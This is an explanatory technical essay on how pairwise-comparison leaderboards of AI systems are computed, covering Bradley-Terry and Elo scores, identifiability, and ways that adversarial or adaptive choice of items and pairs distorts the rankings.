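# Are rankings of AI systems valid when the comparison items are chosen adversarially?

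## How pairwise comparisons become a ranking

Pairwise comparison is a common way to rank AI systems, especially on tasks with no answer key. Two systems respond to the same item, such as a prompt, and a judge decides which did better. The judge may be a person, an answer key or another model. After many comparisons, a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model or the related Elo rating from chess, turns the wins and losses into one score per system, and the order of the scores is the ranking. Human judgments are slow and expensive, so some evaluators no longer draw items at random. They pick items on which the systems differ most, or items that a particular system has already failed, because a small number of these can separate the systems. The resulting scores look the same as scores from randomly drawn items but may not measure the same thing.

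In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) ranked the same seven language models twice. For one ranking they compared each pair of models on ten prompts where the two responses differed most in meaning, and for the other they used random prompts. The prompts were mathematics problems generated from GSM8K, a public test set, and the human judges were told to put correctness first.

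| System | Most-different prompts: rank (Elo) | Random prompts: rank (Elo) | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1 (1157) | 1 (1028) | 92.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 2 (1132) | 5 (1000) | 77.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 (1079) | 2 (1025) | 74.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 (1018) | 3 (1007) | 72.3% |
| QWen-14B-Chat | 5 (953) | 4 (1007) | 60.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 6 (858) | 7 (947) | 11.3% |
| WizardLM-13B | 7 (802) | 6 (987) | 13.5% |

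OpenChat-3.5 ranks second or fifth, depending on how the prompts are chosen. Feng and colleagues used GSM8K accuracy as the reference order, and the ranking on the most-different prompts matches it except in the last two places. This is only weak evidence for choosing prompts this way, because the top five systems in the ranking on random prompts are within 28 points of one another, and with so few judgments per pair, a handful of different votes would reorder them.

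The sizes of the gaps are harder to explain by chance. GPT-4-Turbo stands 355 points above WizardLM-13B in one ranking and 41 points above it in the other. On the Elo scale, the first gap means that GPT-4-Turbo should win 89% of their contests, and the second means 56%. At most one of these percentages can be its chance of winning on a typical problem from the pool. The systems are long obsolete, but both ways of choosing prompts are still in use, and interpreting either number requires looking at how the scores are produced.

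### The Bradley-Terry model

The model is older than its name. Ernst Zermelo published it in the 1920s in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than a dozen separate arguments that lead to it. Each system $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and its probability of beating system $j$ is its share of the two strengths:

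$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A system of strength 4 therefore beats a system of strength 2 in two contests out of three. Statisticians mostly work with the logarithm of the strength, $\theta_i = \ln \pi_i$, which is the system's score. In terms of scores the log-odds of a win are simply a difference:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

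The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about odds. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at exactly 4 to 1. A full table of win probabilities for $n$ systems has $n(n-1)/2$ free numbers, while the model has only $n-1$ (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For fifty systems, the table has 1,225 free numbers and the model has 49.

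To estimate the scores, write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model gives to the observed results, and its logarithm is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} \big[\, w_{ij} \ln \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) + w_{ji} \ln \sigma(\theta_j - \theta_i) \,\big]$$

Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ to zero gives one equation per system, with $n_{ij}$ for the number of contests between $i$ and $j$ and $W_i$ for all the wins of $i$:

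$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The fitted scores make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Much of what is odd about rankings on selected items follows from this equality, because it holds whichever items were used.

Only differences between scores appear anywhere in these formulas, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is arbitrary and the evaluator has to fix it by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero or by giving one chosen system the score zero. It follows that a score from one leaderboard has no meaning on another. (Whether the differences themselves have a unique, finite solution depends on which systems have met and who has beaten whom.)

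A small example shows the fit at work. Systems A, B and C meet 30 times per pair.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 |
| B against C | 20–10 |
| A against C | 24–6 |

A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. In this example, the odds give the strengths directly: the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, which multiply to the observed 4 to 1 for A over C, so the strengths are 4, 2 and 1. The expected wins under these strengths match the observed wins. For A, they are $30 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 30 \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 44$.

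Real tables are never so tidy, and then one solves the equations by repetition. Rewriting them in terms of strengths gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

We start with every strength at 1 and substitute those values into the right-hand side. The first pass gives 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53 for A, B and C, and the second gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. The ratio of A's strength to C's rises from 1 to 2.75 and then to 3.50, and it approaches 4 with further passes.

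This calculation uses only the totals $W_i$ and the schedule $n_{ij}$. Suppose B had beaten A 16–14, A had beaten C 30–0, and C had beaten B 16–14. The totals would still be 44, 30 and 16, so the fit would return exactly the same strengths, with A twice as strong as B, even though B won their series and the three results form a cycle. This is an extreme case of misfit, the failure of any single score per system to reproduce the true win probabilities, and it can't be detected from the scores alone.

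### The Elo scale, and why leaderboards gave up the Elo update

Most leaderboards report scores in Elo points, a scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. It uses the same logistic curve with a different unit, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A Bradley-Terry score in natural logarithms is converted to Elo by multiplying it by $400/\ln 10 \approx 173.7$ and adding a constant. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a lead of 120 points, so in the example above A is 241 points ahead of C and B is 120 ahead. The reported scores also depend on the constant. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds 1500, which would give A, B and C 1620, 1500 and 1380 if their original scores sum to zero. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) fixes one anchor system at 1000, which would give them 1241, 1120 and 1000 with C as the anchor.

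The classical Elo system also has its own way of computing the ratings, which is a separate matter from the scale. It never fits all the results together. After each contest it moves both ratings a little:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is the expected result at the current ratings, and the constant $K$ sets the step size. A surprising win changes the ratings a lot, while an expected one hardly changes them. Recent games count for more, which is sensible for chess players because they improve and decline.

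The drawback of Elo is that ratings depend on the order of the contests. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 with $K = 32$, and each wins one contest. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B's win then counts as a mild upset, worth 17.5 points, and B finishes ahead, 1001.5 to 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit rates them equally in either case.

When two systems are close, the order of contests still affects their ratings even after many contests. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 contests between two systems, shuffled the same outcomes into different orders, and recomputed the ratings each time. When the better system won at least 60% of contests, a single order gave stable ratings. When it won close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and stable ratings required averaging over at least 100 shuffles. Larger values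 of $K$ made the ratings from a single order less stable. Systems near the top of a leaderboard are usually close, so this instability affects the ranks that readers look at first.

Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, began with the Elo update in 2023 and replaced it the same year with a joint fit to all the votes. To steady the Elo ratings, Arena had been averaging them over 1,000 shuffles of the vote order, but the confidence intervals came out too wide. The joint fit gave almost the same ranking with better intervals. Elo suits chess, where results arrive one game at a time and players' strength changes, but Arena holds the complete record of votes and most language models do not change after release. (A hosted model can change without notice, which is why Arena began to list dated versions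 separately.) *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, three members of the Arena team, describes the trade-off in general terms: a score updated after each comparison never converges, which is useful if the systems are changing and a defect if they are not.

*SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, also chose the joint fit because of the order effect, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) treats that fit as the common method of language-model leaderboards. "Elo" on a current leaderboard generally refers only to the scale. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) still computes the Elo update and adds a Bradley-Terry fit for stability, and Feng and colleagues used the update in the opening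 example, averaged over resampled orders.

### Total wins and the Borda count

If every pair of systems meets the same number of times, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the systems by their total number of wins. In voting theory, this total is the Borda count, the number of pairwise victories a candidate collects over all ballots.

The proof takes three lines. Let every pair meet $n$ times, so that $W_i = n \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. Add $n/2$ to both sides. Since $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this supplies the missing term for $j = i$:

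$$W_i + \frac{n}{2} = n \sum_{\text{all } j} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The right-hand side is now the same function of the score for every system, and it increases with the score. So a system with a higher score has more wins, and vice versa. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that this step requires a strictly increasing curve. If the curve has flat stretches, a higher score may not give a higher sum, and the paper recommends ranking by the Borda count in that case.

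The argument does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Even for the circular results above, the order A, B, C can be read as a ranking by share of contests won, with A's share the largest. An evaluator who doubts the model can still defend the ranking on this basis, provided every pair of systems was compared equally often.

When the schedule is unequal, ranking by win rate and ranking by fitted score can give different orders. Suppose A meets only B, 100 times, and wins 60. B also meets a weak system C 900 times and wins 810. B has won 85% of its contests and A only 60%, yet the fit puts A 70 points above B because it adjusts for the strength of the opposition. This adjustment is usually desirable, but it makes the ranking depend on the model's assumption about how odds combine.

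In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used real votes to compare the Bradley-Terry order of systems with the order by raw win rate. In a controlled data set of 11 systems with 501 to 529 contests each, the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. In Arena data on 57 systems with 954 to 30,416 contests each, the correlation was 0.91.

Judges can also declare a tie, an outcome the model doesn't include. The usual remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side, so that 6 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties become 7–3. In the likelihood, a tie then contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_i)$, which is largest when the two scores are equal, so ties pull the systems' scores together. Ties also change what a fitted "win probability" means, since a value of 0.75 could come from 75 wins and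 25 losses or from 50 wins and 50 ties. A tie may mean two good responses or two bad ones, and although Arena's voters have a separate button for "both are bad", the two cases are indistinguishable once counted as half-wins. Some models, including the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models that Fang and colleagues list, give ties their own probability, but the half-win remains the common choice. This choice matters when items are selected, because a rule that avoids items likely to end in ties will widen the gaps between scores even if it favours no system.

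### What the ranking should estimate

The discussion so far has covered how to compute scores, which is a separate question from what an evaluator wants to know. The quantity the evaluator wants to know is called the target quantity, and it should be possible to state it without mentioning any method of estimation. Examples are accuracy on GSM8K and the probability that a judge prefers system A to a randomly chosen rival, on a prompt drawn at random from what users send. Stating a target quantity means naming the systems, the judge, the item population (the full set or distribution of items that performance is supposed to cover) and how much each opponent counts.

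*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes Arena's statistics, estimates the Bradley-Terry scores that would best predict votes over the whole population if every pair of systems were equally likely to meet. Arena does not show all pairs equally often, so the estimator weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair had of appearing. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. The weights adjust only for the choice of pairs, so the item population is, by default, whatever prompts Arena's visitors typed.

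LMArena, as Arena called itself for a time, later published its leaderboard code as a package, Arena-Rank, which fits the Bradley-Terry model with a reweighting step. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still gives that package as its ranking pipeline. Anyone can therefore check the estimator, but doing so can't establish whether the quantity it estimates is the right one for a particular reader, such as a hospital choosing a system to summarise patient notes.

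This separation is why reliability and validity mean different things. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, and validity is how closely they agree with the target quantity. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* reports a correlation of 0.989 between system rankings fitted on two disjoint halves of its prompts, which is a good example of a reliability figure. Confidence intervals also measure reliability. Arena shows a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks compatible with the intervals of all the systems. The spread narrows as votes accumulate, even if the votes come from the wrong prompts.

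This distinction matters most where selection makes a ranking more stable. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) ranked ten reward models, which score answers and are used to train language models or select their outputs. For each pair of reward models, they used the ten items on which the two disagreed most. Over five runs with fresh prompts, most reward models kept the same place or moved by one. Random items gave visibly less stable rankings, so selection increased reliability for the same number of judgments. The order also differed a good deal from that of RewardBench 2, an established benchmark, which Luo and colleagues take as support for their method. The difference could equally mean that the two rankings measure different things, or that one of them is inaccurate. Stability over five runs cannot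 show which explanation is right, because a method that repeats the same error would also produce stable rankings.

### Five rules for choosing the comparisons

The selection rule is how a person or procedure chooses which systems to compare and on which items. The most useful question to ask about it is what information the choice depends on.

Random selection uses no information about the systems. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, each system plays at least 400 contests against opponents drawn uniformly from a pool of 167, each on a random prompt. Adaptive selection uses past results. *Chatbot Arena* describes a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would shrink the confidence intervals most. Selection by disagreement uses the systems' outputs before any judge has seen them. Feng and colleagues look for pairs of responses with little similarity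 in meaning, while Luo and colleagues look for pairs of answers on which two reward models' preferences differ most. Choosing the largest numerical difference in this way is called maximum-discrepancy selection.

Selection on failure means choosing items that a particular system is known to get wrong. Dynabench, a platform that Feng and colleagues mention as a precursor, invites users to submit examples that a given model gets wrong. The choice may also depend on a participant's interests, typically those of a developer with a system in the ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who enter several copies of the same system and benefit from whichever copy gets the luckiest votes.

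People call selection "adversarial" whether questions are chosen because systems disagree on them, because systems fail them, or because they serve a participant's interest, but these methods affect scores quite differently. Suppose systems A and B answer 100 questions that have an answer key. Both are right on 60, only A is right on 20, only B is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 70%. A question counts as a tie if both systems get it right or both get it wrong.

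| Questions in the comparison | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's share of the points | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55% | A ahead by 35 |
| The 30 on which they disagree | 20 | 10 | 0 | 67% | A ahead by 120 |
| The 20 that A fails | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25% | B ahead by 191 |
| The 30 that B fails | 20 | 0 | 10 | 83% | A ahead by 280 |

Comparing the systems only on items where they disagree treats both alike. It more than triples the gap between them but, in this simple case with all the disagreements included, does not change their order. If the comparison includes only items that A fails, A cannot win any contest, so it ranks below the other system even though it is better on the full set.

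Participants who choose the questions will favor those that help their own systems. A's developer would prefer the mix in the last row of the table, and B's the mix in the row above it. Entering copies of a system exploits noise instead. Hays and colleagues report that the top system on Arena won only 58% of its contests with the twentieth-ranked system, a gap of about 56 points, based on tens to hundreds of votes per pair. When margins are that small, a second copy gives the developer another chance to rank higher by luck. If each copy has an even chance of scoring above its true score, and the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two copies will do so. More votes shrink this advantage, and unlimited votes would eliminate it, but the gaps in the table would be the same even with a million questions in the same proportions.

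## What makes the scores identifiable

More votes make the scores more precise only if the scores are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data from the contests would determine all of them up to a common shift. In Fang and colleagues' formulation, once the zero point is set, two different lists of scores must never give the same win probabilities on every compared pair.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the win probability for a pair of systems determines the difference between their scores, so the scores are identifiable if these differences can be chained from any system to any other. This requires a connected comparison graph, where the nodes are systems and the links join pairs that have been compared. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) notes that if the graph splits into separate pieces, each piece needs its own zero point.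 More votes within the pieces would not help rank systems in one piece against those in another.

### Ford's condition

A connected graph is enough to identify the scores with unlimited data from a true Bradley-Terry model, but a finite set of results has to meet a stricter condition. The maximum-likelihood scores are finite and unique up to a shift exactly when, for every split of the systems into two groups, some system in each group has beaten some system in the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits this condition to Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent test. If an arrow is drawn from each winner to each system it has beaten, it must be possible to follow arrows from any system to any other.

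Suppose A beats B 6–4, C beats D 7–3, and no other pair has met. A's fitted score is 70 Elo points above B's, and C's is 147 above D's. Because no games link the two pairs, C's and D's scores can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the likelihood, so five different orders of the four systems fit the results equally well.

Now suppose B and C meet ten times and B wins every time. The graph is connected, and all four systems have both wins and losses. But neither C nor D has beaten A or B, which the win totals don't show. If B's lead over C is 400 points, the model gives the 10–0 result a probability of 39%. A lead of 800 points raises this to 91%, and 1,200 points to 99%. A larger lead always fits better, so the fitted lead is infinite. If C had won one of the ten contests, the fitted lead would be 382 points.

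Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn the arrow test into a procedure. If arrows lead both ways between two systems, the fitted win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead one way only, it is exactly 0 or 1, and if they lead neither way, any value fits equally well. The last case can occur even in a connected graph. If B and C have lost every contest with A and have never met each other, the results can't be used to tell which of them is better. This can easily happen when an evaluator compares weak systems only with one strong reference system.

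Evaluators can check Ford's condition only after the results are in, but they can estimate beforehand how likely it is to hold. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simple bound for a connected graph. With $n$ systems, at least $L$ contests on each compared pair, and a ratio $\kappa$ between the largest and smallest strengths, the probability that the condition fails is at most

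$$n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}$$

For four systems spanning 400 Elo points ($\kappa = 10$), the bound on the probability of failure is 10% at 50 contests per pair and 0.1% at 100. At ten contests per pair, the number Feng and colleagues used, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is conservative because it counts every one-sided series as a failure, even when other results would make the scores identifiable.

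The bound also assumes that every system has some chance of beating every other. Building the item set from one system's failures removes that chance, and a larger sample doesn't restore it. Ties can hide this problem. If B wins nine of ten contests against C and ties the other, counting the tie as half a win for each gives a score of 9.5–0.5 and a fitted lead of 512 points, even though C has not won a contest.

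### How a penalty hides the failure

Many fitting programs avoid infinite scores by adding a penalty. A common choice, the ridge penalty, subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, which pulls every score towards zero, more strongly for larger $\lambda$. A prior distribution on the scores has a similar effect. As Fang and colleagues note, either method gives an answer whatever the results were. This is convenient, but the infinite scores it prevents are the only visible sign of a problem.

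The table below gives B's fitted lead over C in Elo points for the four systems above. The results within each pair stay at 6–4 and 7–3.

| B against C | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never met | undetermined | −109 | −106 | −89 |
| 10–0 | infinite | 895 | 563 | 269 |
| 9–1 | 382 | 376 | 338 | 199 |

In the 10–0 row, the results support placing B above C, but the penalty determines the size of the lead. Refitting with a different $\lambda$ changes the lead by hundreds of points. In the 9–1 row, a small penalty barely affects the lead.

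The first row is worse because refitting the model would not reveal the problem. With small penalties, the program reports that C leads B by a steady 106 to 109 points. It ranks the systems C, A, B, D, although neither A nor B has been compared with C or D. The penalty centres each unlinked pair on zero, and C comes first only because the gap between C and D is wider than that between A and B. The reliable safeguard is to test the graph and Ford's condition directly before fitting anything.

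Stopping an iterative fit early can hide the same fault. Butler and Whelan point out that when a fit reaches its step limit before converging, the usual reason is that some of the estimates do not exist. If the program reports the scores from its last step anyway, they are finite, but their size depends on when it stopped.

### An adversary who chooses only the pairs

So far we have taken the comparison graph as given. Now suppose an adversary can influence which pairs of systems are compared, but the outcomes still follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. An adversary with full control could leave the graph disconnected, so the theory assumes that some random comparisons are made first.

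*Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this semi-random setting as follows. Each pair of the $n$ systems is linked in the comparison graph with probability $p$. The adversary sees the graph and may add any links but not remove any. Each linked pair is then compared $L$ times. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) uses a close variant in which each pair has its own probability of being linked, between $p$ and 1.

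This can happen without malice. Lee and colleagues give the example of a database that starts with one set of items and later adds more. Every pair in the expanded set has some chance of appearing, but pairs from the original set are over-represented. A leaderboard that keeps adding new systems grows in much the same way.

It is not obvious that extra honest comparisons could do any harm. The concern comes from the spectral gap, a number that measures how well the comparison graph holds together. Give each system a number $v_i$, with the numbers summing to zero. With $n_{ij}$ contests between $i$ and $j$, the gap is

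$$\lambda_2 = \min_{\sum_i v_i = 0} \frac{\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

If few contests connect two halves of the field, assigning positive numbers to one half and negative numbers to the other makes the fraction small. A small gap therefore means that a few contests carry all the information about how the two halves compare. The normalised gap measures these connecting contests relative to the number of contests each system has. Adding contests can lower the normalised gap, but never the unnormalised one.

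If the chain A–B–C–D has ten contests on each link, adding 990 between A and B and 990 between C and D raises the plain gap from 5.9 to 9.9. The normalised gap falls from 0.5 to 0.01, because the ten contests between B and C become a tiny share of the total. This does not harm the maximum likelihood fit here, because the fit on a chain treats each link separately. B's lead over C is exactly as uncertain as before, and A's lead over B is known far more precisely.

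An electrical analogy explains why the plain gap is the better guide for maximum likelihood. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each link as a wire that conducts better the more contests it carries. The main part of the error in the difference between two scores grows with the square root of the resistance between them, and adding wires never raises that resistance. In the chain, the resistance from A to D is $\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10} = 0.3$, and the extra contests cut it to 0.102.

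Earlier proofs, however, relied on the normalised gap or on limits to how unequal the systems' numbers of contests could be, so an unbalanced graph was an obstacle for them. Lee and colleagues, for instance, study Rank Centrality, a spectral method that scores each system by the share of time an imaginary walker spends there as it moves from each system to rivals that have beaten it. Their error bound for the unweighted method contains the inverse of a normalised gap, so it becomes useless as that gap approaches zero.

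### Reweighting, and whether it is needed

Yang and colleagues correct for the adversary's links by giving some comparisons less weight in the likelihood. The enlarged graph still contains the original random graph, so giving weight 1 to the original links and 0 to the adversary's would remove the adversary's effect. The evaluator can't tell the two kinds of link apart but doesn't need to, because the algorithm looks for weights between 0 and 1 that maximize the spectral gap while capping each system's total weight at about what random selection would have given it. Keeping only the original links is one candidate solution, so the best weights do at least as well, and an approximate solution is good enough. The weights depend only on which systems were compared, not on the results, and computing them takes time nearly proportional to the size of the graph.

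With these weights, the largest error in any score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npL}}$$

as long as the range of strengths is bounded and $npL$ is at least of order $\log^3 n$. Here $npL$ is roughly the number of contests that random selection alone gives each system, so four times as many halve the error. The adversary's additions do not appear in the formula, which means they cannot spoil the guarantee but do not improve it either. If the $K$-th and next-best systems are $\Delta$ apart, the method finds the exact top $K$ with about $n\log n/\Delta^2$ random contests in total. Except when $\Delta$ is large, no method can succeed with substantially fewer.

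Lee and colleagues apply the same weights to Rank Centrality. Their bound has an extra factor of $1 + \sqrt{n}/(np)$, which is at most about 2 if random selection gives each system at least about $\sqrt{n}$ opponents. For 100 systems, that is ten opponents each. The theorem also requires at least $10{,}240\,h^2$ contests per linked pair, where $h$ bounds the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. Hays and colleagues' Arena data had only tens to hundreds of votes per pair, so the theorem helps explain how the error scales but does not provide a guarantee for an actual leaderboard.

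In simulations with up to 135 systems, Lee and colleagues found that weighting helped on a badly unbalanced graph and made little difference on a random one. The unbalanced graph had three blocks. All pairs within the first block were compared, as were all pairs between the first and second. Systems in the first block were never compared directly with those in the third, and the remaining pairs were rarely compared. This is harsher than the theorem's setting because some pairs had no chance of being compared.

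Yang and colleagues had proved that maximum likelihood does not need the weights when systems fall into clusters and meet more often within them, but they left the general case open. Yang and Ma (2026) settled it in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, showing that neither plain maximum likelihood nor plain Rank Centrality needs reweighting. Their bound depends on the plain spectral gap, so extra comparisons can only improve it. The bound holds even if the adversary sees the first results and the true scores before choosing the additional pairs, provided that the initial graph is well connected and the new outcomes still follow the model.

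The table gives the main bounds for a bounded range of strengths, leaving out constants.

| Result | Method | Largest error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Weighted maximum likelihood | $\sqrt{\log n/(npL)}$ | $npL$ at least of order $\log^3 n$ |
| Lee and colleagues | Plain Rank Centrality | $\sqrt{\log n/(npL)}$ | Normalised gap stays above a fixed level |
| Lee and colleagues | Weighted Rank Centrality | $\sqrt{\log n/(npL)}\,\big(1+\sqrt{n}/(np)\big)$ | Many contests per linked pair |
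| Yang and Ma | Plain versions of both | $\log n\,\sqrt{\log n/(npL)}$ | $npL$ at least of order $\log n$ |

Dropping the weights adds a factor of $\log n$ to the proven bound, but it may not increase the actual error. When Yang and Ma simulated an adversary who added every missing pair among the bottom third of the systems, the errors of both plain methods fell, and both did about as well as the weighted likelihood.

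They also replayed real Arena votes for the 30 language models with the most comparisons, using two schedules of 1,650 comparisons each, 110 per model. One schedule repeated contests within fixed groups of three, and the other kept drawing new random pairings. The median spectral gap was 8.0 for the repeated contests and 95.0 for the random pairings, and the random pairings gave scores closer to a reference fitted on held-out votes. If error scales as one over the square root of the gap, as the bound suggests, the repeated contests should give errors about 3.5 times as large. A new system that is compared mostly with close relatives can therefore collect many votes and still have a poorly determined place in the ranking.

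Unbalanced comparisons remain a problem for confidence intervals. Han and colleagues prove that plain maximum likelihood converges however unevenly the pairs are sampled, as long as every pair has a large enough chance of being compared. The usual intervals also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, and the proof of this requires more balance. The busiest system must not have too many contests relative to the number expected if every pair had only the minimum chance. An adversary can break that condition by adding comparisons, in which case the scores would still converge but the intervals could be wrong.

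These theorems assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that the adversary chooses only pairs. Each contest between A and B must be an independent draw with the same win probability. An adversary who also chooses the items can change that probability. In the earlier example with 100 questions, A leads B on the full set but trails on the questions that A fails. A scheduler could give every pair the same number of contests on either set. The comparison graph would then be balanced in both cases, and the weights would be identical because they depend only on the graph. The theorems do not protect against this, because the fit can converge precisely to scores for the wrong set of questions.

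## Choosing pairs from past results

Evaluators who depart from random pairing usually do so just to reduce the number of votes they need. Even a leaderboard with many votes can have an uncertain order. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, give the example of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the top system's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. Evaluators can respond by collecting more votes on systems that are close together in the ranking or newly added. They then use past results to choose the next pair.

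### The information in one comparison

The reason for matching close systems comes from the shape of the likelihood. Write $d = \theta_i - \theta_j$ for the gap between two systems and $p = \sigma(d)$ for the chance that $i$ wins. A win adds $\ln \sigma(d)$ to the log-likelihood and a loss adds $\ln \sigma(-d)$. Both terms have the same second derivative, $-p(1-p)$. Its size is the Fisher information in one comparison:

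$$I = p(1-p)$$

More information makes the likelihood peak more sharply and reduces the error. If two systems are compared $n$ times, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

Information is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. At $p = 0.95$, which corresponds to a lead of 512 Elo points, it is 0.0475, so 5.3 contests between these unequal systems give as much information as one contest between equals. After 100 contests, the standard error is 35 Elo points for the even pair and 80 for the uneven one.

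With more than two systems, the evaluator has to divide the contests among the pairs. Suppose A, B and C are evenly spaced from strongest to weakest, and the aim is the smallest joint confidence region for their scores. If the three are equal, each pair should get a third of the contests. As the spacing grows, the best share for A against C shrinks. It reaches zero at a spacing of 184 Elo points, where a contest between A and C gives half as much information as one between neighbours, and it stays at zero for wider spacings.

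Classical papers on such schedules include Glickman and Jensen's *Adaptive paired comparison design* (2005) and Graßhoff and Schwabe's *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model* (2008). The best schedule depends on the scores that the evaluator is trying to estimate, so an adaptive design uses the current estimates instead and updates them as results arrive.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies the same idea to test items, choosing them to suit each language model's estimated ability. With 2% of the full evaluation budget, its ranking had a correlation of 0.73 (Kendall's τ) with the full-budget ranking, 0.12 higher than with random sampling. But Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried several rules on synthetic data and found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than the more adaptive ones.

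### When the choice of pairs can be ignored

It might seem that a fit to adaptively chosen contests must correct for the choice. There is a simple argument that it need not. Let $a_t$ be the pair that meets in contest $t$, $y_t$ the result, and $H_{t-1}$ the record of everything before it. If the scheduler looks only at that record, the probability of the whole data set splits in two:

$$P(\text{data};\theta) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid H_{t-1}) \times \prod_t P(y_t \mid a_t;\theta)$$

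The first product describes the scheduler. However complicated it is, it does not contain the scores $\theta$, so it does not affect which scores maximise the likelihood. The second product is the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) gives this factorisation for contests held in rounds. Donald Rubin set out the general condition, called ignorability, in his 1976 work on missing data. Here the missing data are the results of contests that never took place.

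The argument holds only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. If the model is wrong, the fit is a compromise between pairs that gives more weight to pairs with more contests. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of contests, all three systems get the same score. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, A comes first, C is 30 points behind A, and B is 30 points behind C. If B and C have the extra contests instead, B comes first. Sargent and colleagues make the general point that when the model is wrong, different ways of sampling pairs can give different rankings, however many votes there are.

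Their remedy is to weight each vote, as Arena does, by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing. This requires the evaluator to always give every pair some chance of appearing. Sargent and colleagues also use a language model to predict human votes, which reduces the random sampling needed, but they prove that some is still needed unless the predictions are perfect.

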